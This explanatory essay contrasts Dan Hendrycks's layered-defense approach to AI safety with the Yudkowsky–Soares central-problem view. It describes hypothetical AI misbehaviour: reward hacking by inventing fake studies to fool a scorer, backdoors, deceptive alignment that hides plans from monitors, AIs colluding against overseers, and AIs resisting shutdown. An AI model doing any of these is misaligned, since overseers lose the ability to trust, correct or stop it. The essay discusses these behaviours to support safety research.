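# Dan Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety on AI safety as many problems with layered defenses

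## Is AI safety one central problem or many?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of it. Researchers disagree about whether it is one central problem or many. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, hold the central-problem view, which is that AI safety depends on solving one difficulty, giving a very capable AI the right goals. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco, sees many research problems with partial solutions, and wants to layer those solutions so that one catches what another misses.

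### How a model comes to have an objective

In machine learning (ML), a model is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A program sets the weights through training, which starts with random values and repeats a short cycle. The program runs the model on examples and computes the loss, a score that is low when the output is good. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, each cycle replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to the weights, and η is a small step size. After enough cycles the model does its task well, but its weights contain no explicit instructions for a programmer to read and check. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) calls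 them "inscrutable".

The loss is the training objective. A model can also have its own objective, in the sense that we can best predict its behavior by supposing that it picks actions because they lead to a certain result. For example, a chess program finds moves that tend toward checkmate whatever the opponent does. Misalignment is a mismatch between the result a model pursues and the result people want.

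Sometimes the designers cause the mismatch by choosing a poor measure. A company that wants satisfied readers but trains its recommendation system on clicks may get a system that draws clicks without satisfying them, a failure known as proxy gaming. Even a perfect measure would not guarantee a match, because training adjusts weights only according to results on the training examples, and many different objectives can produce the same results there. For example, a program trained on a video game in which a coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level may learn to reach the coin or merely to run right. Its score will be the same either way until someone moves the coin.

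A wrong objective is only a nuisance as long as people can switch the model off. The greater fear is of systems that surpass people at planning, persuasion and engineering. Such a system would have a reason to resist its operators whatever its objective, because almost any objective is easier to reach if the system keeps running, holds more resources and escapes correction. That would be an existential risk (x-risk), one that could permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential, including by extinction. Many AI researchers take the possibility seriously. Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Inside an AI laboratory, however, a 10% estimate can be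 shorthand for enormous uncertainty, as Axios noted in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Such estimates also don't specify what the danger consists of, and Hendrycks and the MIRI writers disagree about that.

### The case for one central problem

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, set out the case in 43 numbered points about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. He sets a low standard for success, and would accept an AGI that carries out some enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks the problem can be solved, and guesses that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The difficulty, he argues, is that science usually advances through repeated failure, but once a system is powerful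 enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong, a failed attempt leaves nobody to learn from it. The methods therefore have to work on what he calls the "first critical try".

Yudkowsky also expects five other developers to be able to build a system that could destroy the world two years after the first developer can, so restraint by the leader only buys time. He thinks building only weak, safe systems does not help either, because a system too weak to be dangerous is too weak to stop the next developer.

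Practice on weaker systems would still be valuable if its lessons carried over, but Yudkowsky doubts that they would. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection optimized our ancestors for one exact criterion, leaving descendants, but humans did not come to pursue it. They came to like food and sex, which led to children in the ancestral environment, and when they became intelligent enough to invent contraception, they used it. He expects training by gradient descent (the cycle of small corrections above) to fail in the same way. He also argues that training corrects a model's false beliefs about the world, because they lead to bad predictions, but not a goal that fits the loss on every training case and departs from it elsewhere, because such a goal produces no error during training.

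Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, illustrates this asymmetry by comparing competence to a valley with many slopes leading into it, because the same habits of accurate and useful reasoning help with nearly every task. Competence does not determine what a system uses it for, and no similar slope leads toward the goals people prefer. He therefore predicts a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities start to work far outside its training but its good behavior does not. He imagines a company that trains its AIs in games and simulations to take instructions, accept shutdown and answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AIs' abilities increase sharply, and they stop accepting shutdown because it would interfere with almost any goal they might now have.

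If this is right, warnings will be scarce, because well-aligned and badly aligned systems would both behave well before the turn. Yudkowsky argues that deliberately deceiving the programmers is itself a problem that requires a capable system. He roughly estimates that if it is about the median problem in order of appearance, half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear only after AIs can hide them. Any warnings that do come may not alarm anyone. On the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that each escape attempt will be slightly more competent than the last and will therefore seem like an old story.

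The book divides history into a Before, when AI can neither kill everyone nor resist changes to its goals, and an After, when it could do both. People must develop their methods in the first period and rely on them in the second. A passage from the book's online supplement, which a reader reproduced in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, compares this to testing whether a co-worker named Bob would make a safe dictator by making him mock dictator of a town. The townspeople can still beat him up, so his good conduct there shows little. The supplement also considers having researchers try to simulate a real opportunity for betrayal. Applying the results to the real case would then depend on a theory of how AI minds change as they grow more capable, and nobody could test that theory beforehand. Yudkowsky returned to the point in *Irretrievability* (2026),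 where he mocks imaginary engineers who think an antenna for software updates keeps their space probe within reach after launch.

Soares applied this view to other people's research in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), where he asked whether each of a dozen or so research programs would survive the sharp left turn. He objects that training an AI to be truthful presupposes a way to make any goal at all survive the turn, which nobody has. Another plan trains a second system to report what the first one knows. Soares argues that the reporter will either fail to follow the first system's new concepts or keep up with them and need aligning itself. In the same post, his colleague Rob Bensinger makes a similar complaint about image classifiers that ask for guidance when they are unsure. He thinks making them cautious is as different from aligning AGI as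 building a safe bridge is from building a safe elevator. The comparison is directly relevant to Hendrycks, because much of his early research was on the reliability of image classifiers.

Soares endorses work on other problems, and calls a solution to the hard problem necessary but not sufficient. He says that a hundred fairly uncorrelated attempts on the hard problem, by two hundred people, would start to make him hopeful, but his forecast is "death by problem not assailed". He and Hendrycks therefore both favor a varied portfolio of research, though Soares wants the variety aimed at a single problem.

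The argument rests on one precedent, evolution, which Yudkowsky admits is "our one data point". Natural selection could not foresee the problem and adjust its method, whereas human engineers can. The argument also assumes that the last step differs from all the earlier ones in the respect that matters. An alignment researcher in the discussion of the book disputes this. He expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable and trusted with somewhat more, and finds it unlikely that they would hide bad intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks. If the outcome were bad, he says, people would have had "many shots and missed them all". Another participant answered that repairs made along the way still face their decisive test only once, when an AI really can take over. That is correct, but it does not show that the repairs would fail. Things often work outside the conditions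 they were developed in, as a third participant suggested by remarking that a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

Lawfare's review of the book therefore considers its thesis unproven, since the thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system. More experience may not settle these questions soon. Soares concedes that his model predicts little further advance evidence, which he calls inconvenient, but he says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could certain advances in capability without a sharp left turn. His argument establishes that good behavior in a weaker system is poor proof of good behavior in a stronger one. The evolutionary analogy is too weak to also establish that the lessons from weaker systems are worthless.

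### Hendrycks, CAIS and three texts

Hendrycks came to AI safety as a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. With Kevin Gimpel he developed the GELU, a small mathematical function used in many language models, and he led the work on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects that AI companies long used to compare their products. In 2022 he co-founded CAIS, a nonprofit that does technical and conceptual research, runs a computing cluster and supports newcomers to the field. CAIS is best known for a one-sentence statement of May 2023, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hendrycks has also advised Elon Musk's company xAI, for $1 a year and no equity, according to TIME's profile *Dan Hendrycks*.

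His way of dividing the subject comes from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper that Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané published in 2016. They used a cleaning robot as their running example and listed five kinds of accident for researchers to work on. The robot might knock over a vase while crossing the room, or cover its own cameras so that it sees no mess. It might also behave badly where frequent human checking is impractical, try something dangerous while learning, or make mistakes in a building unlike the ones it trained in. AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022) includes the paper, although the paper's examples are mostly domestic. The paper matters here because it divides safety into separate problems that researchers can study with ordinary experiments, and doesn't claim that any one of them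 is central.

Steinhardt and Schulman also wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), with Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini, then at Google. It kept the earlier paper's form but widened the scope from accidents to include attackers, hidden functions inside models and the security of the organizations that use them. Hendrycks and colleagues define ML safety as ML research that aims to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme ones. They meant the paper as a roadmap, and much of its introduction explains why the work should start early. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense that found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. Solutions also need years of scrutiny. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four color theorem, for example, passed peer review and stood for years before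 anyone found the flaw. Yudkowsky would agree about starting early, but he would deny that years of scrutiny under safe conditions can show whether a solution will hold under dangerous ones.

In June 2022, the same month *AGI Ruin* appeared, Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika published "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research". It applies concepts from the engineering of hazardous systems to existential risk, to help researchers judge whether a given piece of work raises or lowers that risk. Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* followed in 2024, though its copyright page says 2025. It is written for students and other readers without a technical background, and its topics include the safety of single AI systems, safety engineering, game theory and international governance.

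Across these texts, Hendrycks argues that AI safety is many problems. Giving an AI good objectives is part of alignment, which is one of four research areas, alongside robustness, monitoring and systemic safety. No solution in any of these areas is likely to be complete, so protection has to come from layering incomplete solutions, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up.

Part of Hendrycks's reason is that misaligned goals are only one route to disaster. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, organizational failures and rogue AIs, and the central-problem view is mainly about the last. A perfectly obedient AI would still be dangerous in the hands of someone who wanted to start a pandemic. Soares considers it a misdiagnosis to worry about bad people controlling an AGI, because he thinks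 nobody will be able to control one without first solving the hard problem. Which of them is right about misuse depends largely on how long AI stays both powerful and controllable, because the longer it does, the more of the total danger comes from the people who control it.

### From research to states and institutions

In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues already doubted that markets and regulators would produce safety on their own. Their example was the 737 MAX, which Boeing rushed to keep up with competitors and which crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people. They still proposed research as the remedy, arguing that regulators could demand more if researchers had solutions ready.

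Hendrycks's later work gives governments a larger role. He had told TIME that the corporate laboratories were "potentially a bit of a distraction", and that an international military arms race in AI would have an 80% chance of ending in a catastrophe that killed all or most of humanity. "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), which he wrote with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes deterrence as the main response to that danger. A state that came close to decisive superiority in AI would threaten its rivals' survival, so they would sabotage its project by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by striking data centers. The prospect of sabotage should deter states from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It also proposes keeping advanced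 chips and model weights away from terrorists and investing in domestic chip production. This deterrence works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project in time and can reach it, and both are harder with software than with missile silos.

In *Suicidal Compassion*, published in AI Frontiers on September 9, 2026, Hendrycks turns from rival states to the staff of AI companies. He criticizes total utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, no matter whose. If AIs could feel far more pleasure than humans from the same resources, the theory would favor giving them the resources, even if humanity did not survive. Hendrycks argues that many influential people at AI companies lean toward this theory and calls their influence an "insider threat". He cites an estimate by the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals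 are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. He writes that it may make sense for the US government to block that influence as AI takes over more of AI development.

The evidence doesn't fully support the charge. Critch's figure is one researcher's estimate, and much of the other evidence is friendships, marriages and past ties to the effective altruism movement. The essay grants that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction, and it reports no decision in which any of them put AI welfare above human survival. It argues against impartiality mostly by pointing to conclusions that readers will dislike.

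Together, the two later works do shift emphasis from technical research to states and institutions. The shift began before 2025, since the textbook already had a long chapter on governance, and it fits Hendrycks's original claim that AI has many hazards and needs many protections. Yudkowsky and Soares have also turned to governments, urging them in their book to stop the race to superintelligence, but for a different reason. In his essay, Hendrycks asks whose values should guide AI and proposes that AIs follow commonsense morality, with more care for those one is closely connected to. This assumes developers can give an AI the values they choose. Soares thinks working out how to aim an AGI at all is harder than deciding where to aim it.

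## The four areas of research and how they depend on each other

Hendrycks uses "alignment" to cover both choosing an AI's goals and working out how to make it pursue them. Alignment includes five of the twelve problems that he and his colleagues listed in 2021. They placed the other seven under robustness, monitoring and systemic safety, and argued that an AI with good goals would still be unsafe if researchers neglected those seven.

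### The twelve problems

Robustness is a system's ability to withstand attackers, unusual situations and extreme events. Unusual situations are hard for a self-driving car, for example, because it should recognize stop signs that are tilted or half hidden but ignore others, such as one on a shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Each case is rare, but a single mistake can kill someone, and even petabytes of driving data had not solved the problem by 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues want systems that handle rare events better than people do, since human institutions coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19.

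Attackers are a separate problem because they choose inputs to cause mistakes. Researchers usually study this with images. Given an image x that a classifier f labels correctly, the attacker looks for a change δ, with size ‖δ‖ below a small limit ε, such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). Hendrycks and colleagues think the field concentrates too much on this version of the problem. Someone disguising malware to get it past a detector has no reason to make only tiny changes.

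Monitoring means detecting hazards in and around a model. One problem is anomaly detection, which flags events unlike those in a model's training data so that an operator can investigate or the system can switch to a cautious fallback. Detectors must raise few false alarms, or operators will start to ignore them. Another problem is getting models to represent their own knowledge accurately. For example, a weather model is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when it forecasts a 70% chance of rain. A supervisor who can rely on such figures knows when to overrule the model. This problem also includes honesty, which means asserting only what the model believes.

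The third monitoring problem is hidden functions. If an attacker slips doctored photographs into the training data of a face-recognition system that controls a building's door, the system may learn to admit anyone who wears a certain piece of jewelry. Ordinary tests will not reveal this backdoor because the system works normally for everyone else. Some hidden functions appear without an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, learned arithmetic as they grew larger, although nobody had trained them specifically for it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest planting known backdoors in models to test whether detectors can find them.

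In this scheme, alignment means giving AI systems good objectives and getting them to pursue those objectives safely. Value learning is the attempt to capture goals such as wellbeing, which are harder to measure than clicks. Getting a system to act on its knowledge of values is a separate problem, since sociopaths can know what is moral and not act on it. The third problem is proxy gaming. For example, an AI playing a boat-racing game got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. Value clarification means using AI to help with unsettled ethical questions, perhaps starting with a system that does well in the philosophy olympiad. The last problem is unintended consequences, which researchers might reduce by building systems that prefer reversible actions.

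Systemic safety concerns the setting in which people use AI. Even a well-designed AI runs on ordinary computers that attackers can break into, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose using machine learning to detect intruders and patch insecure code. They also propose forecasting tools for political and military leaders. Nuclear weapons worked reliably during the Cold War, but misunderstandings between governments still brought the world close to catastrophe.

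### An AI that games its score

Hendrycks and colleagues classify proxy gaming as an alignment problem, but they look for remedies in robustness and monitoring. An example shows why. A company wants an assistant that gives answers people approve of. People cannot rate millions of answers, so the company collects a sample of ratings and trains a second model, the scorer, to predict them. It then trains the assistant to give the answers the scorer rates highest.

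Let S(x) = A(x) + e(x), where S(x) is the scorer's rating of an answer x, A(x) is the approval people would actually give it, and e(x) is the scorer's error. Training pushes S up by improving the answers, which raises A, or by finding answers for which e is large.

Suppose people would give an honest answer to a hard question 7 out of 10, and the scorer also gives it 7. Another answer cites an impressive study that does not exist. People would give it 2, but the scorer gives it 9 because its training included few such answers. The assistant will learn to invent studies. Even if the scorer is right about 999 answers in 1,000, that offers little protection, because the assistant's training is in effect a search for the answer the scorer gets wrong.

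The assistant is exploiting the scorer's errors, much as an attacker exploits an image classifier's. Robustness researchers try to find those errors first. They search for answers that the scorer rates highly and people do not, then retrain the scorer on them. Once it gives the invented study a 2, the honest answer scores higher. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue that if gaming the scorer becomes difficult enough, the assistant may pursue the real objective instead. But retraining fixes only the errors that researchers find, and progress on this kind of problem has been slow. In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside noted that no model was as robust as a human even at recognizing handwritten digits.

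The monitoring remedy tries to detect the exploitation without changing the scorer. An anomaly detector might detect that the assistant has suddenly begun citing far more studies. Another program could check claims that human raters don't have time to verify. If either found a problem, the operators could stop the training.

Monitoring is especially important when the raters are fooled. If they believe the invented study is real and give it a 9, then A is high, e is zero, and a perfectly robust scorer will still reward the deception. The fault is in using approval as the measure, so part of the problem is still an alignment problem.

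The detector is also a model, and it makes errors. If the company penalizes the assistant whenever the detector raises an alarm, the assistant may become honest, or it may learn to invent studies that the detector misses. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want monitoring systems to be robust too. Hendrycks and Woodside also report a more radical objection, that two sufficiently intelligent AIs will collude whatever their goals, in which case a detector that is hard to fool would not help.

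### Is a good objective enough?

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that safety requires work in all four areas. An AI with bad objectives may be dangerous even if it is secure. But one with good objectives can still be attacked, or pursue the wrong goal when it meets an event very unlike its training. Someone may also take control of the software it runs on, or use the AI to do harm. In arguing for cybersecurity, Hendrycks and Woodside write that alignment will matter very little if people or other AIs can hack an aligned system and misalign it.

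This argument shows that alignment is not sufficient for safety. It does not refute the central-problem view, because Soares already calls a solution to the hard problem necessary but not sufficient. To refute that view, one would have to show that people can do without a solution, or that comparable dangers would remain once they had one. Security comes closest to meeting the second condition. A defender of the view could answer that a superintelligence with the right goals would secure its own computers. That may be true, but it doesn't help with earlier systems that are powerful enough to be worth stealing and too weak to protect themselves.

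The example of unfamiliar events is weaker evidence against the central-problem view, partly because the two sides use terms differently. When an unusual event leads an AI to pursue the wrong goal, Hendrycks and colleagues call it a failure of robustness. Yudkowsky and Soares see a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it elsewhere as the central problem. Some of the disagreement about how many problems there are is therefore about how much "alignment" covers. Attackers, stolen models and reckless governments are separate problems under either definition.

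Hendrycks and Woodside looked for problems that suit experiments with existing models and that researchers can work on without making AI more capable in general. They mention the danger that a trained model will pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on, but only among "possible additional areas", and they expect research on the version involving subgoals to need more capable AI first. This danger is close to the difficulty that Yudkowsky and Soares consider decisive. Because Hendrycks and Woodside chose their problems partly for tractability, their list cannot show that this difficulty is only one among many of similar weight.

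The 2021 paper warns that a system may break its objective into subgoals and then prioritize them over the objective itself. In notes for the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks explained that the paper used systems theory to motivate this kind of problem because that would convince more people. Hendrycks and Mazeika also present planted backdoors as a small-scale model of an AI that behaves well until it can safely misbehave. The weakness of this approach, as Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledge, is that an AI might hide its plans very differently from the way researchers hide a backdoor.

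### Which problems deserve the most work

Hendrycks and colleagues rated each problem from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability. A three for importance means that progress would directly reduce the more plausible risks of permanent catastrophe. A three for neglectedness means that the leading conferences consistently publish few papers on the problem, and a three for tractability means that a large effort would quickly pay off. These were the ratings in 2021:

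| Area | Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Rare and extreme events | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robustness | Attackers | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Monitoring | Calibration and honesty | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Hidden functions | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Value learning | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Turning values into action | 2 | 2 | 3 |
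| Alignment | Proxy gaming | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Value clarification | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Alignment | Unintended consequences | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Systemic safety | Cybersecurity | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Systemic safety | Informed decisions | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Anomaly detection helps against many hazards, and researchers can measure their progress on it. Value clarification, by contrast, had almost no researchers and no obvious way to begin. In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside wrote only "Nothing" under the heading for current research on it. Defense against attackers and cybersecurity have the same importance rating, but a new researcher could expect to contribute more in cybersecurity, where there was little competition and plenty of easy work left.

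The authors call the table a rough sketch, and its ratings are their own judgments. Within a year, Hendrycks and Mazeika had raised the importance ratings of value clarification and defense against attackers to three and lowered the tractability rating of anomaly detection to two. The later paper's closer focus on existential risk may explain part of the change. The ratings apply only to the next researcher who joins, because the neglected problems would soon be crowded if the whole field followed them. Hendrycks and Woodside decline to name a single most important problem because they want the field to diversify.

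### How the list changed

The 2022 list also has twelve problems in the same four areas, but some of the problems are different. Hendrycks and Mazeika added honest AI, power aversion, which means training models not to gain more power than a task requires, and cooperative AI, which aims to help AIs and people avoid conflict and jointly restrain any AI that seeks power. Rare events, proxy gaming and unintended consequences no longer have their own entries. The 2021 paper had already treated honesty as part of monitoring, listed power-seeking among unintended goals, and named cooperation as a possible future area.

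Honesty moved from monitoring to alignment, though Hendrycks and Woodside say in a footnote that detecting lies would fit monitoring better. The treatment of proxy gaming changed more. In 2022 it was mainly a reason to study robustness against attackers, and Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that it was "not clearly an area in its own right". Hendrycks's 2024 textbook discusses it under robustness, in chapter 3, and its discussion of alignment focuses on deception and power. That brings his account of alignment closer to the concerns of Yudkowsky and Soares.

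Problems can move easily between areas because the areas classify protections more than dangers. An AI that lies to win approval calls for a scorer that is hard to fool, a detector for lies, and training in honesty, so an author can reasonably file the problem under any of the three corresponding areas. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that much of the field would also fit under security, transparency and machine ethics.

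The areas still involve distinct kinds of work. For example, researchers would test a method for catching lies differently from a method for training a model not to lie. But the problems in these areas are not all independent. The scorer and the lie detector are both learned models, and both can be fooled by inputs unlike those in their training data. Progress on that weakness, or the lack of it, would affect both.

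### Robustness and cybersecurity in 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Models that help with open problems in mathematics can still miscount the mugs. The questions come in families of four close variants, so the researchers could measure how often a model was right on a single try and whether it stayed right across repeated tries and variants.

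The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently. Random errors would explain much of the drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). The lower figure is still the relevant one for a system that must perform the same task safely again and again. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

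The exam supports the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that high average accuracy can hide unreliability. The researchers chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the exam does not measure everyday error rates. Its questions also involve no attackers or extreme events, so it tests a weaker standard than full robustness, and models that are inconsistent on easy questions do not meet even that standard.

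The 2021 paper warned that AI could lower the skill needed for hacking and expressed hope that AI would also learn to repair insecure code. Developments in cybersecurity have since gone beyond what the paper described. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access so they could secure their own software.

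Project Glasswing has the aim that Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed, but its tool is not the kind Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted. They favored clearly defensive techniques, such as threat detectors, and excluded automated penetration testers, which break into systems to find weaknesses. The same abilities that Anthropic offered to defenders made Mythos dangerous.

Restricting access gave defenders a head start of about two months. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. From then on, keeping those abilities away from attackers depended on monitoring to recognize dangerous requests and on robustness to prevent attackers from tricking the safeguards.

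## Layered defenses and whether they would fail together

Hendrycks takes his case for layering from safety engineering, a discipline that developed around aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. Safety engineers assume that every protection will sometimes fail, and ask how much risk remains when several work together. That depends heavily on whether the protections fail at the same time.

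### How each area reduces risk

Hendrycks and Mazeika start from an equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The hazard is a source of danger, which can vary in how common and how severe it is. Exposure is how much people or systems come into contact with the hazard, and vulnerability is how easily that contact harms them. The equation is a way to sort remedies. Its multiplication signs indicate only that the three factors interact, so it isn't a formula for calculation.

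In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues used a wet floor to illustrate how different kinds of safety research reduce risk. Young adults are less vulnerable than elderly people to serious injury from a fall, and robustness research likewise makes systems harder to harm. People who heed a warning sign are less exposed to the water, and monitoring gives operators a similar warning. A fan that dries the floor represents systemic safety because it improves the surroundings. Hendrycks and colleagues gave no wet-floor example for alignment, which makes the AI itself less hazardous, but a mop that leaves less water behind would be one.

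An extended version divides the result by the ability to cope, or recover after an accident. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that if people lose control of a powerful AI, this ability may be zero. As it approaches zero, the risk grows without limit. They conclude that no fixed level of reliability is good enough for existential risks, and that developers should keep improving reliability.

They measure reliability in "nines". If p is the chance of success, the number of nines is k = −log₁₀(1 − p), so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each additional nine makes failure ten times less likely. If the chance of a permanent catastrophe is the same every year, reducing it from 1% to 0.1% adds one nine and lengthens the average wait from about 100 years to about 1,000.

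### What three layers are worth

Defense in depth means using several different protections so that the failure of one does not cause a disaster. *Safe Design Principles*, a set of exercises on the website of the Center for AI Safety textbook, gives the example of someone who checks that a boat is sound, learns to swim and wears a lifejacket. The best-known illustration of the idea is the Swiss cheese model, from James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents. Each protection is a slice with holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. In the 2021 paper, the slices are areas of safety research. In the textbook, they also include safety culture and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

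The textbook suggests that each layer often adds about one nine of reliability. In its example, training makes an AI refuse 90% of harmful requests, an artificial conscience prevents 90% of the harmful actions the AI might take in pursuit of its objective, and AI watchdogs catch 90% of misbehavior. If these layers fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single layer.

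Between these extremes, suppose that some condition has a 5% chance of occurring and defeats all three layers when it does, as a violent storm might defeat the boat, the swimmer and the lifejacket. Each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, so without the condition it must fail about 5.3% of the time. The chance that all three fail is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501,

or about 5%. This is fifty times the figure for independent layers, although each layer has the same failure rate in both cases. Someone who tested the layers one at a time could not tell the two cases apart.

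A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely change the total failure rate. But a layer that fails half the time would cut that rate to 2.5% if it failed independently of the others. A mediocre defense of a new kind can therefore reduce risk more than a good one of a familiar kind.

The textbook's example assumes that each layer removes 90% of the remaining risk, which depends on the layers failing independently. The requests that get past the training may be the best disguised, and those may fool the watchdogs too. The textbook's plan for unexpected abilities is more convincing. Developers would increase computing power in small steps, test for dangerous abilities, release the model to a few users at first and keep monitoring it afterward. These protections operate at different times, so a danger that the tests miss may still be discovered while few people have access.

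### Which alignment techniques fail together

AI companies have widely adopted the language of layered defenses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that Google DeepMind appeals to defense in depth in its plans against misuse, and that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. They also cite the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which concluded that no current method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs. This finding is a reason to use several methods, but it doesn't show that they fail independently.

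Dung and Mai knew of no earlier study devoted to that question. They compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, for example in lost performance.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
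- **Collusion:** AIs that should check each other cooperate against their overseers.
- **Spillover:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behavior in many other areas.
- **Evaluation:** judging work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalization:** good behavior in training turns into dangerous behavior elsewhere.

In the table below, "yes" means that Dung and Mai think the condition could defeat the technique.

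| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Evaluation | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: people rate answers | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback: an AI rates answers by written principles | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
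| Debate: two AIs argue before a human judge | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering: researchers alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI: a system explains and predicts but has no goals | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification: a person splits up tasks for weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger one | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

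The first three techniques are cheap and fit current practice, but they share five weaknesses. A company that used all three would have defenses close to the correlated layers in the calculation above. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these weaknesses, but they cost more, and a company that adopted them could fall behind its competitors. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop them.

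Debate and representation engineering complement each other. In a debate, each AI gains by exposing the other's lies, which could reveal deception, but the method fails if the two collude or if the judge cannot follow the argument. Representation engineering needs neither a judge nor a second AI, though a model that became deceptive early might evade it. Their only shared weakness is dangerous generalization. It is still unclear whether debate works in practice and whether developers can combine it with current training.

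Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical and partly inconsistent. For example, they mark iterated amplification in their table as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They count any condition that creates a non-negligible chance of failure, so two techniques can both be marked "yes" for the same condition and still rarely fail together. They also leave out monitoring, safety testing and governance, which they consider promising additional layers. Their results therefore concern layers within alignment and do not show whether Hendrycks's four areas would fail together.

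### A system that looks for the holes

The central-problem view implies that defenses in the four areas might fail together. In deceptive alignment, an AI behaves as if it shared its developers' goals because it is being trained or tested. Such a system would show little bad behavior for training to correct, and it could pass robustness tests. If it were capable enough, it could also hide its plans from monitors and find security flaws in the computers it runs on. The defenses would then fail together because the system was looking for a way past them, rather than by chance, as in the Swiss cheese model.

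In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues described simple digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" whenever they were monitored, and compared them to the Volkswagen cars designed to cheat on emissions tests. They warned that a model skilled at planning might also be skilled at hiding deception.

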